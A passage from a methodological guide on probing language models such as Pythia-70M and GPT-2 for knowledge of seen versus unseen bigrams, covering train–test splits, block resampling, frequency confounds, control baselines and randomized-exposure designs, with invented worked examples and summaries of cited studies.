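The four pairs of a set must stay together in either the training data or the test data. Suppose the researcher puts three pairs of set 4 in the training data and only "legal kettle" in the test data. In training, "legal" then occurs only in the seen pair "legal counsel" and "kettle" only in the seen pair "copper kettle". A probe that has memorized tokens will therefore wrongly label "legal kettle" as seen. It will also mislabel the test pair if any of the other three is left out instead. Splitting up recombined sets can thus push the test score below chance and hide a real effect of familiarity.

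The simplest way to get a token-disjoint split is to use each token in only one set, so that each set can go on either side of the split. With the hypothetical 15,000 tokens that passed the earlier filters, this allows at most 3,750 sets, though far fewer will meet the other requirements. It also makes sense to keep forms of the same word, such as "curtain" and "curtains", on the same side, since their embeddings are probably similar.

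If tokens have to be reused, the researcher can link all sets that share a token and keep each group of linked sets on one side of the split. In a large dataset, the links may join nearly all the sets into one group. It is then better to divide the tokens first and recombine pairs separately on each side. Dividing the tokens after recombination wastes most of the data, because sets with tokens on both sides can't be used. If 20 percent of tokens go to the test side at random, all four tokens of a set end up there with a probability of 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent, which leaves about 16 of 10,000 sets for testing. Another 41 percent of sets fall entirely on the training side, and the remaining 59 percent have tokens on both sides.

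A third part of the data, again with its own tokens, should be used to choose the layer and the probe's settings. Testing a probe on each of Pythia-70M's six layers and reporting only the best score would inflate the result. If six probes guessed independently on 120 test pairs, the best would score about 56 percent on average.

### Why pairs that share a token are not independent

Suppose the test data contain a larger block built from "velvet" and "lunar". The seen pairs are "velvet" with "curtain", "jacket" and "ribbon", and "lunar" with "orbit", "eclipse" and "module". Swapping the second tokens between the two groups gives six absent pairs, so the block has 12 pairs but only two first tokens. If the probe works well for "velvet", it will probably get several of the "velvet" pairs right, so these pairs provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs.

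Suppose there are ten such blocks with no tokens in common, 120 pairs in all, and the probe gets these numbers right (invented for illustration):

12, 11, 11, 10, 8, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5

The total is 80 out of 120, or 66.7 percent. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.667 × 0.333 / 120) = 4.3 percentage points

and the 95 percent interval would run from about 58 to 75 percent.

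Resampling can account for the shared tokens. The program randomly draws ten blocks from the original ten with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the accuracy on this sample, then repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times. The spread of the results indicates how much the accuracy depends on which tokens are in the test data.

In this example, the accuracies of the ten blocks have a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, so the standard error is 21.7 / √10 = 6.9 points. The interval now runs from about 53 to 80 percent, and its lower end is much closer to chance. The 120 pairs give about as much precision as 47 independent ones. With only ten blocks, even this interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

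Using several prompts per pair can make the mistake worse. With ten prefixes, the test data would have 1,200 prompts. If the accuracy stayed at 66.7 percent and the researcher treated every prompt as independent, the interval would narrow to 64 to 69 percent, even though the test contained no new tokens. The resampling should keep all the prompts for a block together.

| Unit treated as independent | Number | 95 percent interval |
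|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,200 | 64–69% |
| Pair | 120 | 58–75% |
| Block of pairs with shared tokens | 10 | 53–80% |

When a probe works for some tokens and not for others, treating the pairs as independent makes its accuracy look more precisely measured than it is, and resampling by block widens the interval. For other probes, resampling by block can narrow it instead. A probe that uses only the second token gets exactly half of every recombined set right, so all blocks have the same accuracy and the interval has zero width.

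If the test pairs don't form separate blocks, the program can draw the first and second tokens separately. Each pair then counts as many times as its first token was drawn multiplied by the number of times its second token was drawn. For example, if the program draws "velvet" twice and "curtain" three times, "velvet curtain" counts six times.

The best way to narrow the interval is to use more blocks, so for the same number of pairs, many small blocks are better than a few large ones. If accuracy varied between blocks as much as it does here, an interval of plus or minus 5 points would need about 73 blocks, or 876 pairs. A calculation that assumed the pairs were independent would give only about 340 pairs.

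## Checking whether token frequency still explains the result

Even after matching, small differences in token frequency remain between the seen and absent groups, and a probe could use them. A few quick checks show how much of the probe's score token frequency could explain.

### How closely models follow frequency

Some of the evidence concerns surprisal, the negative log-probability that a model gives a token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.64 gives a surprisal of 0.45, and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9. Rare tokens have high surprisal in most contexts, so surprisal reflects both how common a token is and how well it fits the text before it.

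In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the log-probabilities that models give to words in ordinary sentences from only three measures: the word's overall frequency (its unigram probability), its probability after the four preceding words according to corpus counts, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They tested more than 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), including some from Pythia models of every size.

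Early in training, when frequency has its strongest influence, these three quantities explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then fell, but stayed at 50 percent or more even for the largest models. Smaller models continued to depend more on frequency, which is a concern for Pythia-70M.

The models had different tokenizers, so Michaelov and colleagues counted words, but they divided the word counts by the number of tokens in the corpus. This makes every word's frequency too low by the same factor. That is a constant shift on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't affect how well frequency predicts the models' behaviour. The error does slightly distort the estimates for longer sequences, which fall back on word frequency when a sequence doesn't occur in the corpus. Michaelov and colleagues think these details are unlikely to have changed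 the overall patterns, but their results are about words and may differ somewhat for tokens.

Frequency can also explain why surprisal predicts another variable. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compares how well surprisal and word frequency pick out the 353 most novel of 15,155 metaphorical words that people had rated for novelty. Frequency did better at all eight Pythia sizes and at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-70M.

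| Model | Correlation of surprisal with frequency | AUC of surprisal | AUC of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M after 128 training steps | 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.899 |
| Pythia-70M, fully trained | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-12B, fully trained | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The correlation is between ranks, with rarer words ranked higher. Surprisal was best at detecting novel metaphors when it followed word frequency almost exactly. Someone who looked only at surprisal's AUC might have concluded that a small, barely trained model has an especially human sense of novelty. The same mistake is possible with unseen bigrams, and among the eight model sizes, Pythia-70M has the surprisals that follow frequency most closely.

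Both studies measure predictions, but frequency is also visible in a model's parameters. A language model scores every possible next token by multiplying its final activations by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. *The Direction of Ignorance* looks for a single direction in the space of these rows along which a token's position predicts its log frequency. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, one direction explained 75 to 81 percent of the variance in log frequency among the more common tokens. The direction is absent before training and appears within a few thousand steps. The analysis didn't include Pythia-70M.

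The final activations lie further along this direction when the context contains little information. They stay far along it in shuffled text, and suddenly move far along it again where two unrelated articles meet. A nonsensical pair that is absent from the corpus may have a similar but smaller effect. A probe on the last layer could then detect that the model is falling back on overall token frequencies, whether or not it has seen the pair before.

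### A blind baseline

A blind baseline is a classifier that predicts the seen or unseen label without access to the model's activations. Its inputs are log c(a), log c(b) and surface features, such as each token's length in letters, whether it starts with a capital, and how many documents contain it. It can't use the pair count or the PMI because they reveal the label.

The baseline should use the same training and test pairs as the probe. Logistic regression is a natural start, but a method that can learn thresholds and combinations, such as a set of decision trees, is also worth adding because a weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is.

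If the baseline has an AUC of about 0.5, its features can't explain the probe's score, although other features might. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the experiment provides no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond those features. Most results fall in between, for example 0.80 for the baseline and 0.88 for the probe. The activations then contain some information about the label that the baseline's features don't, but that information isn't necessarily about familiarity.

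Unlike the label counts, the baseline counts don't have to be exact. Michaelov and colleagues repeated their analysis with counts from a corpus the models hadn't trained on, and their results changed little. Momen and Zarrieß got similar results whether they used a general list of English word frequencies or counts from Pythia's training text.

A high baseline score doesn't prove that the probe relies on frequency. One way to test this is to correlate the probe's output with log c(a) and log c(b) across the absent pairs alone. These pairs all have a count of zero, so differences in exposure to the pair can't produce a correlation. If the probe's output still rises towards "seen" as the tokens get more common, it is responding to token frequency or to something correlated with it.

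Recombined sets allow an exact test. Any score that adds one part per token has the same total for the seen pairs as for the absent ones, so the scores of one group must lie between those of the other. If the seen pairs have the highest and lowest scores, one scores above both absent pairs and the other above neither, so the AUC within the set is exactly 0.5. The result is the same if the absent pairs have the highest and lowest scores. Averaging the within-set AUCs is therefore safer than reporting accuracy, which can reach 75 percent with such a score.

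### A probe on the input embeddings

The blind baseline covers only the features the researcher thought of. Embeddings contain many more properties of single tokens, including part of speech and topic. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) used linear regression to predict the average probability that a model gives each token. The input embeddings of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model explained 81 percent of the variance in the logarithm of this probability. The figure was 89 percent for the smallest GPT-2, and close to zero when they tried to predict random numbers instead. A token's average probability is close to its frequency in ordinary text, so a linear probe can very likely predict token frequency from the embeddings.

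For this check, the researcher joins the input embeddings of a and b into one list (1,024 numbers in Pythia-70M) and trains the same kind of probe on it. No layer of the model has processed these numbers, so they contain no trace of the two tokens appearing together in the prompt. A linear probe on them produces an additive score like the one described above. Its AUC within recombined sets must average 0.5, and any other value indicates an error in the data or the code.

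A small neural network is a more demanding comparison because it can combine the two embeddings. For instance, it might learn that tokens from the same subject area usually form seen pairs. If it does as well as the probe on a deeper layer, that probe's score doesn't show that the model recognizes the pair. If the deeper probe does clearly better, processing the two tokens together has added information or at least made it easier to extract.

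The layers where a probe works best can also help show whether it is detecting frequency. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that, in the lower layers of three language models, activations for common tokens lay near the centre of the distribution and those for rare tokens lay at the edge. This effect weakened towards the upper layers. A probe that works best in the first layer or two is therefore more likely to be detecting frequency. But a probe that works well only in the last layer may also be detecting frequency, because of the direction in the unembedding matrix.

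### An untrained model and shuffled labels

EleutherAI's Pythia checkpoints include one from before the first training step, when the parameters were random. A researcher can run the same prompts through this untrained model and train a probe on its activations. The embeddings don't yet contain anything about frequency or meaning, and in a token-disjoint split the probe can't reuse what it has memorized about particular tokens. The AUC should therefore be about 0.5. If it is higher, the probe is predicting the label from something the model didn't learn in training. Perhaps the same tokens appear on both sides of the split, or the prompts for seen pairs are longer.

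A variation keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes only the layers. If the probe still does as well as it does on the trained model, its score doesn't depend on anything the layers learned.

For the check with shuffled labels, the researcher randomly reassigns "seen" and "unseen" before splitting the data, retrains the probe, and repeats this a few hundred times. In a recombined dataset, it's best to flip a coin for each set of four and either keep its labels or swap them all, so that every set still has two pairs of each kind in the right arrangement. All prompts for a pair must share one label.

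The average AUC over these repetitions should be 0.5. A higher average means that the procedure inflates the score, for example because prompts for the same pair appear in both the training and test sets or because the researcher picks the best layer on the test data. With 60 seen and 60 absent test pairs, 95 percent of the AUCs would lie between about 0.40 and 0.60 even if all the pairs were independent, so a real AUC of 0.58 would be within the range expected by chance.

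Neither check can detect a frequency confound. The untrained model has no information about frequency, and shuffling removes the label's correlation with frequency along with all its other correlations. A probe that only detects rare tokens passes both checks, so the blind baseline is still needed.

### Performance within narrow frequency bins

Suppose 90 percent of the seen pairs and 10 percent of the absent pairs consist of common tokens, and the rest consist of rare ones. A classifier that can only distinguish common tokens from rare ones has an AUC of 0.90. Among only the common-token pairs, or only the rare-token pairs, it gives every pair the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

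To detect a classifier that relies on token frequency, the researcher sorts the test pairs into bins by the frequency of both tokens and calculates the AUC in each bin. An average over the bins should give more weight to bins with more comparisons between seen and absent pairs. A bin with five of each has only 25 comparisons, so its AUC alone means very little.

Running the blind baseline in the same bins shows whether they are narrow enough. It also helps to look at each bin's results before averaging. If the probe beats chance only in the bins with the rarest tokens, poorly trained embeddings are the likely reason. Similar results at all frequencies would be hard to explain by token rarity.

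### Pairs where frequency and familiarity conflict

In most data, familiar pairs also have common tokens. A test set can reverse this by combining seen pairs of fairly rare tokens, such as the parts of a well-known name, with absent pairs of much more common tokens, such as the invented pair (marble, Tuesday). A probe that detects token frequency will then rank the absent pairs as more familiar and get an AUC below 0.5, while one that detects familiarity will stay above 0.5.

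A value near 0.5 is ambiguous because the probe may use both signals, which then cancel out. The conflicting pairs should appear only in the test set, because a probe trained on them can learn the reversed rule that rare tokens mean "seen".

This test can rule out frequency as the main explanation, but it can't rule out meaning. Seen pairs of rare tokens are mostly names and technical terms, while absent pairs of very common tokens are mostly odd or ungrammatical, so a probe that only detects nonsense would still do well.

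### When an AUC of 0.90 falls to 0.64

Suppose a probe on the third layer of Pythia-70M has an AUC of 0.90 on a set without matching. The researcher builds a matched set, retrains each classifier on it, and gets these results (all invented):

| Classifier | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Blind baseline | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Small network on input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.57 |
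| Probe on the untrained model | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Probe with shuffled labels, average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without matching, token counts and surface features predict the label almost as well as the probe does, so the probe's 0.90 is not evidence of familiarity. On the matched set, the baseline using those features scores 0.52. Matching therefore removed nearly all their information about the label, and they can't explain much of the probe's 0.64.

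If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.64 means the two averages are about 0.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.8 before matching. The best threshold would classify about 60 percent of the pairs correctly. This signal is weak, but it can be real if the AUC interval from resampling whole blocks excludes 0.5.

AUCs don't add, and the two sets contain different pairs, so the ratio of 0.14 to 0.40 doesn't show that familiarity accounts for 35 percent of the original result. With the same normal distributions, a frequency signal with an AUC of 0.89 and an independent second signal with an AUC of 0.64 give a combined AUC of 0.90. The second signal therefore raises the AUC by only 0.01 in the unmatched set, and a researcher who only compared 0.90 with 0.89 could have missed a real effect.

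The probe also has to be retrained on matched pairs. The original probe gives most of its weight to frequency, which is noise in the matched set, so under the same assumptions its AUC there would be about 0.54. On a set of conflicting pairs, with an equally large frequency difference in the opposite direction, its AUC would fall to 0.14. Frequency doesn't help separate matched pairs, so a probe retrained on them should not rely on it, and its AUC would stay at about 0.64 on both sets.

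The network trained on the input embeddings reaches 0.57, so part of the remainder probably comes from how well the two tokens fit together in meaning or grammar. The gap between 0.57 and 0.64 needs its own interval, calculated from the same resampled blocks for both classifiers. If the gap is reliable, the third layer contains information about the pair that the network couldn't extract from the embeddings. That information could be a trace of the pair's appearance in training or a better representation of whether the phrase makes sense. Frequency checks can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on the pairs is more promising.

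### A claimed detector of known bigrams in GPT-2

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) found directions in language models' activations that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete. A 2025 post, *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, looks for the mechanism behind findings like these in GPT-2 Small. It claims that neuron 2946 in the first layer typically activates at about 2 on known bigrams, mostly names, and very little on unknown ones.

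In GPT-2, unlike in Pythia, each layer's attention runs before its MLP, so a neuron in the first layer can receive information about the previous token. A later version of the post, *localising recognition*, describes how the neuron appears to work:

1. The current token b makes a direct contribution to the neuron, which is high if b often ends a known bigram.
2. Attention head 7 compares b with the tokens just before it. If (a, b) is a known bigram, nearly all the head's attention goes to a. Otherwise the attention spreads over about five tokens.
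3. Each token that the head attends to makes its own contribution, in proportion to its share of the attention. Tokens that often begin known bigrams have a positive contribution, while articles, prepositions and other filler words have a negative one.

A recombined set shows which step depends on the pair. The contributions below are invented, and spread attention is assumed to contribute −0.5.

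| Pair | From b | From a, with full attention | Total with full attention | Total if attention spreads on unknown pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fossil fuels (known) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| pepper spray (known) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| fossil spray (unknown) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| pepper fuels (unknown) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

If the head always attended fully to a, the neuron would only add up two properties of single tokens and couldn't separate the known pairs from the unknown ones. All the information about the combination comes from the head's attention.

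#### How the evidence was gathered

According to the later version of the post, the neuron was found and checked using five known pairs (" George Bush", " hot dog", " Social Security", " real estate" and " Air Force") and five unknown pairs (" Shark car", " Hot cat", " Arctic vine", " Time swing" and " Bottle Loop"). The search used three pairs of each kind, and the check used the other two. The groups share no second tokens and are not matched for frequency, so a neuron that responds to words like " Security" and " estate" after any token would also distinguish the groups.

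Ten pairs are also very few for a layer with 3,072 neurons. If each neuron had an independent one-half chance of being active on each pair, one in 1,024 would separate all ten correctly by luck, or about three neurons in the layer. This is only a rough guide because real neurons don't behave like coin flips, and an activation of about 2 is much stronger than the search required.

The main evidence is a list of bigrams that the post extracts from the model's parameters without using any text. For each second token, the filter keeps the first tokens to which head 7 would give far more attention than average. This leaves about a million of the 2.5 billion possible pairs, an average of 20 first tokens per second token. The filter then adds the two tokens' contributions to neuron 2946 and keeps the pairs whose total exceeds a threshold.

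The result includes " Wall Street", " Hong Kong", " ice cream", " Harry Potter" and " fossil fuels". A random draw from 2.5 billion pairs would contain almost nothing like these, so the circuit has information about which tokens belong together. The post's author estimates from reading the list, without comparing it with counts, that at least half of the bigrams are real.

The list also has many false positives, such as " Serge Johnson", " Marshall Kong" and " Capitol dioxide". For many famous surnames, the filter returns about five first names. The author guesses that first names contribute a lot to the neuron because they occur in many names the model has learned, and that head 7 often confuses names. The head has only 64 numbers per token to summarize 2.5 billion possible combinations, so some mix-ups are unavoidable. The later version of the post predicts such errors, since most pairs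 never occur in text and training therefore doesn't correct the head's mistakes on them.

The list suggests that single tokens matter. " Serge" is the first token in nine of roughly 190 pairs, including " Serge sheets" and " Serge balls". The second stage of the filter assumes that the head attends fully to a, so it can only add properties of single tokens. The author reports that this stage made the list much cleaner. Part of the apparent skill at finding known bigrams therefore comes from favouring tokens that are typical of names and fixed phrases. This is closely related to the frequency confound, but it depends on how often a token begins or ends such phrases. Matching on c(a) and c(b) wouldn't remove it.

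#### What a matched set would settle

Recombined sets would remove the token-frequency confound, because each token appears equally often in known and unknown pairs. A researcher could take several hundred established bigrams, swap their second tokens within narrow frequency bins, put every pair after the same prefix, and record the neuron's activation. If the AUC within sets averaged about 0.5, the neuron would be responding to typical first and second tokens. A clearly higher average would show that it responds to the combination. Measuring head 7's attention on the same pairs would test the proposed mechanism directly.

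Such a test would also need the earlier filters, because several first tokens on the list, such as " Kend" and " Columb", look like word fragments that are rarely followed by a new word. As with the phrase probes, a high AUC wouldn't show that the neuron responds mainly to known bigrams in ordinary text.

Pair counts also miss tokens that often occur close together but seldom side by side. On the list, " Call Duty", " Ghost Shell", " Madison Garden" and " Major Baseball" presumably come from "Call of Duty", "Ghost in the Shell", "Madison Square Garden" and "Major League Baseball". A head that looks back over several tokens may treat the two tokens as a pair anyway. A set of absent bigrams should therefore leave out pairs in which b often occurs within about five tokens after a. A researcher can count these nearby occurrences in the same pass over the corpus as the bigrams.

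GPT-2's training text is unpublished, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether " Serge Johnson" is a mistake by the circuit or a person mentioned in a few hundred web pages. Even a perfect set could only compare established phrases with combinations absent from OpenWebText, not pairs the model saw with pairs it never saw. It also couldn't establish how many times a pair must occur in the training text before the neuron responds to it. For that, a researcher would have to look for a similar neuron in a model with public training data, such as the smallest GPT-Neo or, from the second layer on, Pythia-70M.

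## Controlling which pairs a model sees during training

Matching can balance token frequency and even plausibility between seen and unseen pairs, but not properties that nobody has measured. Some of those properties probably explain why one pair is in the corpus and another isn't.

Random assignment removes such differences on average. The researcher first chooses the pairs, then randomly selects which of them the model will read. Suppose half of 400 pairs are parts of names and nobody has noticed. If the researcher randomly splits the pairs into two groups of 200, the shares of names in the two groups will differ by less than 10 percentage points about 95 percent of the time. The same holds for any other property that half the pairs have, and longer lists typically give smaller differences. The drawback is having to edit a corpus and train models on it.

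### Designing the experiment

The best candidates are sensible pairs that already occur in at least 100 different documents. People wrote all of them, so the pairs that end up unseen make as much sense as the others. The researcher sorts them into groups of four with similar counts and similar token frequencies, and randomly gives one pair in each group 0 occurrences, one 1, one 10 and one 100. (Pairs that are common enough allow a fifth level of 1,000.)

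With four versions of the corpus, the levels can rotate, so that every pair gets every level once:

| Pair | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus C | Corpus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| velvet curtain | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| copper kettle | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| lunar orbit | 10 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| marble statue | 100 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A model trained on corpus D has seen "velvet curtain" 100 times, while one trained on corpus A has never seen it. Comparing the two models holds the pair's meaning, grammar and spelling constant.

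Editing the text takes more care than assigning the levels. If the invented counts used earlier are scaled down to a corpus of 10 billion tokens, "velvet curtain" would occur about 300 times and "velvet" about 33,000 times. To leave 10 occurrences of the pair, the researcher removes 290 passages, which also removes 290 occurrences of each token. The researcher then restores the unigram counts by adding passages from a reserve text in which "velvet" and "curtain" occur with other words.

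In this example the correction is small, because the pair accounts for less than 1 percent of the occurrences of "velvet". But removing "Hong Kong" would remove most occurrences of "Hong", and few other passages could replace them. The model would then have a poorly trained embedding for "Hong" as well as an unseen pair. It is best not to use pairs for this that make up more than a few percent of either token's occurrences.

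A simpler edit recombines pairs within the text. This keeps every unigram count the same, but it produces nonsensical sentences such as "The usher pulled back the velvet orbit" and lowers the counts of both original pairs.

With any method, the zero level should also exclude capitalized and plural forms. The remaining occurrences should be spread evenly over the training run. Otherwise, a pair could seem familiar only because it appeared recently in training.

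Each corpus needs several training runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting parameters and usually the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, including Pythia-70M. Average accuracy was similar across copies, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions often differed. By the end of training, agreement between copies of the same size was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So if a pair looks more familiar in one model than in another, the seed may be the reason.

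Neurons in different runs don't correspond to each other, so each model needs its own probe. One can then compare the probes' outputs for each test pair at 0, 1, 10 and 100 training occurrences, averaged over seeds.

### Verbs at controlled frequencies

An early experiment of this kind used BERT, an older Google language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia to find out whether it learns subject–verb agreement as a general rule or memorizes which subjects go with which verbs.

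To test a model, they hid the verb in a sentence and checked whether the model gave the correct form ("the section adds") a higher score than the wrong one ("the section add"). Most of the test sentences were grammatical but meaningless, made by putting 200 nouns and 336 verbs into 56 sentence frames, such as "the [subject] of chaperones [verb] a long history". Apart from the subject, the sentences contained no clue to whether the verb should be singular or plural.

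With the unedited text, BERT made errors in 15.6 percent of nonsense sentences whose subject and verb had occurred together in training and in 17.6 percent of those whose subject and verb had not. Always picking the more frequent subject–verb pair would have given error rates of 41.2 percent on the seen pairs and 50 percent on the unseen ones. BERT's gap was larger in natural sentences, where its error rate was 3.3 percent for seen pairs and 8.8 percent for unseen ones, perhaps because natural sentences with seen pairs also contain other helpful clues.

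Wei and colleagues then took control of the frequencies. They chose 60 verbs, such as "announce" and "teach", and removed every sentence that contained them. They put back enough sentences for each verb to occur a set number of times in the singular and equally often in the plural, and trained a new model for each of nine frequencies. The total size of the corpus changed by less than 1 percent. These are the error rates on nonsense sentences for five of the nine models:

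| Occurrences of each verb form | Error, seen pairs | Error, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.4% | 14.5% |

Between 10 and 10,000 occurrences, the error rate fell by about 30 points for both seen and unseen pairs, and the gap between them stayed below 3 points. At 10,000 occurrences, the model did slightly better on the unseen pairs. The large gap in the first row is weak evidence because the seen group there has only 672 sentences, or about 12 different pairs in 56 frames each.

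So the verb's frequency mattered far more than whether the model had seen that verb with that subject. BERT seems to have learned whether each word is singular or plural and applied a rule that works for new combinations. A probe for the verb's grammatical number supports this, since it was also more accurate for more frequent verbs.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a study of familiarity. First, Wei and colleagues controlled how often each verb occurred but not which subjects it occurred with. The division into seen and unseen pairs therefore wasn't random, and it changed from model to model because more frequent verbs appear with more subjects. Second, a pair counted as "seen" if both words had occurred in the same sentence, not necessarily next to each other.

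The larger problem is that knowing how often a subject and verb occurred together is of little use for this task. To choose between "add" and "adds", a model needs to know whether the subject and each verb form are singular or plural. Its error rates could therefore be equal for seen and unseen pairs even if its activations differed clearly between them. Wei and colleagues also held the frequency of one verb form constant while increasing that of the other. BERT increasingly chose the more frequent form even where it was wrong, yet a probe could still tell from the activations whether the verb was singular or plural about as well as before. Activations can thus contain information that the model's predictions don't reflect.

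That result also matters for editing a corpus, because making "velvet jacket" more frequent lowers the share of "velvet" occurrences followed by "curtain", even if the count of "velvet curtain" stays the same. Using each token in only one experimental pair prevents changes to one pair from affecting another in this way.

### Randomized exposure in larger models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied how models memorize whole texts, such as book passages, short biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies in the training data, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, once with the inserted texts and once without.

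Before inserting anything, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the chosen texts, so that the number of copies would be correct. They placed the copies between existing documents, with end-of-text markers around them, and never split one across two training sequences. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus. An earlier study found that models can get noticeably worse when repeated text exceeds 3 percent.

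This method doesn't carry over directly to bigrams. Each occurrence of a bigram needs to be in a different passage, so that a probe can't respond to a memorized passage instead of the pair. Removing natural copies is also harder for short sequences, and the researchers dropped short texts that might have had many accidental matches.

However, the *Hubble* models are public and could be useful without further training. The inserted texts presumably contain some bigrams, particularly in names, that occur nowhere else in the corpus. How often each of these appeared in training was random. A researcher could find them by counting all pairs in the corpus without the insertions, place them in new contexts, and compare pairs from texts inserted 0 times with pairs from texts inserted 256 times. This would test the effect of seeing a pair together with its passage, in models at least 14 times as large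 as Pythia-70M.

### An artificial language in which every token is equally common

A researcher who uses an artificial language can decide which pairs occur without editing natural text. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses one with four types of token, M, N, P and Q, which always appear in that order. There are 40 tokens of each type. The P tokens and the Q tokens are each divided into four groups of ten, and a P token can only come before a Q token from the corresponding group. So 400 of the 1,600 possible P–Q pairs occur, and the other 1,200 never do.

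The full language has 320,000 strings, not counting an extra token that shifts their position. Each of the 160 tokens occurs in 8,000 strings, and each permitted P–Q pair occurs in 800. The seen and unseen pairs therefore do not differ in token frequency.

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on 95 percent of the strings and saved them at regular intervals. In one example, after 15,000 iterations, a model's 40 most probable next tokens after a P token were exactly the 40 Q tokens, but some Q tokens that had never followed this P token in training ranked above some that had. The N and P tokens all ranked lower, although they had never followed this P token either.

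In 100 models with different seeds, the broad types emerged first and the small groups last. This resembles Kapatsinski's finding that GPT-2 at first treated all contexts with the same middle token alike. At some stages of training, a model can rank an unseen pair above a seen one because the unseen pair fits a general pattern. A probe trained on a checkpoint from such a stage might fail even if the labels are correct and the matching is perfect, so testing several checkpoints is worthwhile.

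The effect may be weaker in ordinary models. These transformers have one layer and one attention head. Their embeddings have only four numbers each, compared with 512 in Pythia-70M, so there is little room to distinguish 40 similar tokens. Wang and colleagues warn that extrapolating to large language models isn't easy, partly because real tokenizers split words into pieces. The unseen pairs also break a rule of the language, whereas the best unseen pairs in natural text are missing by chance.

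### Before and after in a released model

Researchers who can't train a model can use the checkpoints of an existing one. The tools that Biderman and colleagues published for Pythia let them look up when a pair first appeared in training and compare the checkpoints from before and after that point.

Each training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion tokens. There are checkpoints at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step. From step 1,000, consecutive checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

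If a pair occurs n times at random points in the run, it first appears, on average, at step 143,000 / (n + 1). The probability that it hasn't appeared by step 10,000 is (1 − 10,000/143,000)^n. The counts for the two named pairs are the invented counts used earlier.

| Occurrences in the whole run | Average step of the first one | Last checkpoint before that step | Not yet seen at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
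| 1 | 71,500 | 71,000 | 93% |
| 10 | 13,000 | 12,000 | 48% |
| 100 | 1,416 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 143 | 128 | practically none |
| 9,000 (velvet curtain) | 16 | 8 | practically none |
| 1,500,000 (social security) | 1 | 0 | practically none |

"Social security" occurs about ten times in the very first batch, so only the randomly initialized model hasn't been trained on it. The last checkpoint before "velvet curtain" first appears is typically step 8. According to van der Wal and colleagues, Pythia models start to give better than random answers only around step 1,000, and by then the model has seen "velvet curtain" about 63 times. Comparing step 8 with step 1,000 would mostly measure how a model learns English. No pair with at least 1,000 occurrences, the threshold for "frequent" suggested earlier, has a usable checkpoint from before the model first saw it.

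While rare pairs are appearing in training, the model also changes for other reasons. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* traced when four language models learned each of 611 words, and found that word frequency alone explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in timing. A pair of fairly rare tokens may therefore look more familiar at a later checkpoint only because the model has learned the individual tokens.

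Pairs that haven't yet appeared can serve as controls for this general progress. The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in pairs that appeared) − (change in pairs that haven't appeared yet)

In an invented example, a group of pairs first appears between steps 40,000 and 41,000, and the average surprisal at the second token falls from 11.2 to 10.7. Over the same steps, it falls from 11.3 to 11.1 in the control pairs, which appear only after step 41,000. The estimated effect of appearing in that interval is −0.5 − (−0.2) = −0.3. The same calculation applies to the output of a probe, provided one fixed probe works at both checkpoints.

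In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) applied this method to whole training sequences in Pythia, with held-out text as the control. They assume that, without the training text, results for both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, and that the text has no effect before the model trains on it.

For bigrams, the first assumption is fairly safe if both groups have the same total count, because shuffling then decides which pairs come early. Matching on the number of documents is better still, because a pair that occurs once in each of ten documents is likely to appear sooner than one that occurs ten times in a single document. The second assumption can fail if the model has already been trained on "Velvet Curtain" or "velvet curtains", so the researcher should look up the first occurrence of every form.

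The advantage of this design over most matched sets is that the control pairs should make as much sense as the seen pairs. Somebody wrote every pair in both groups, and the control pairs are unseen only because of the order of the data.

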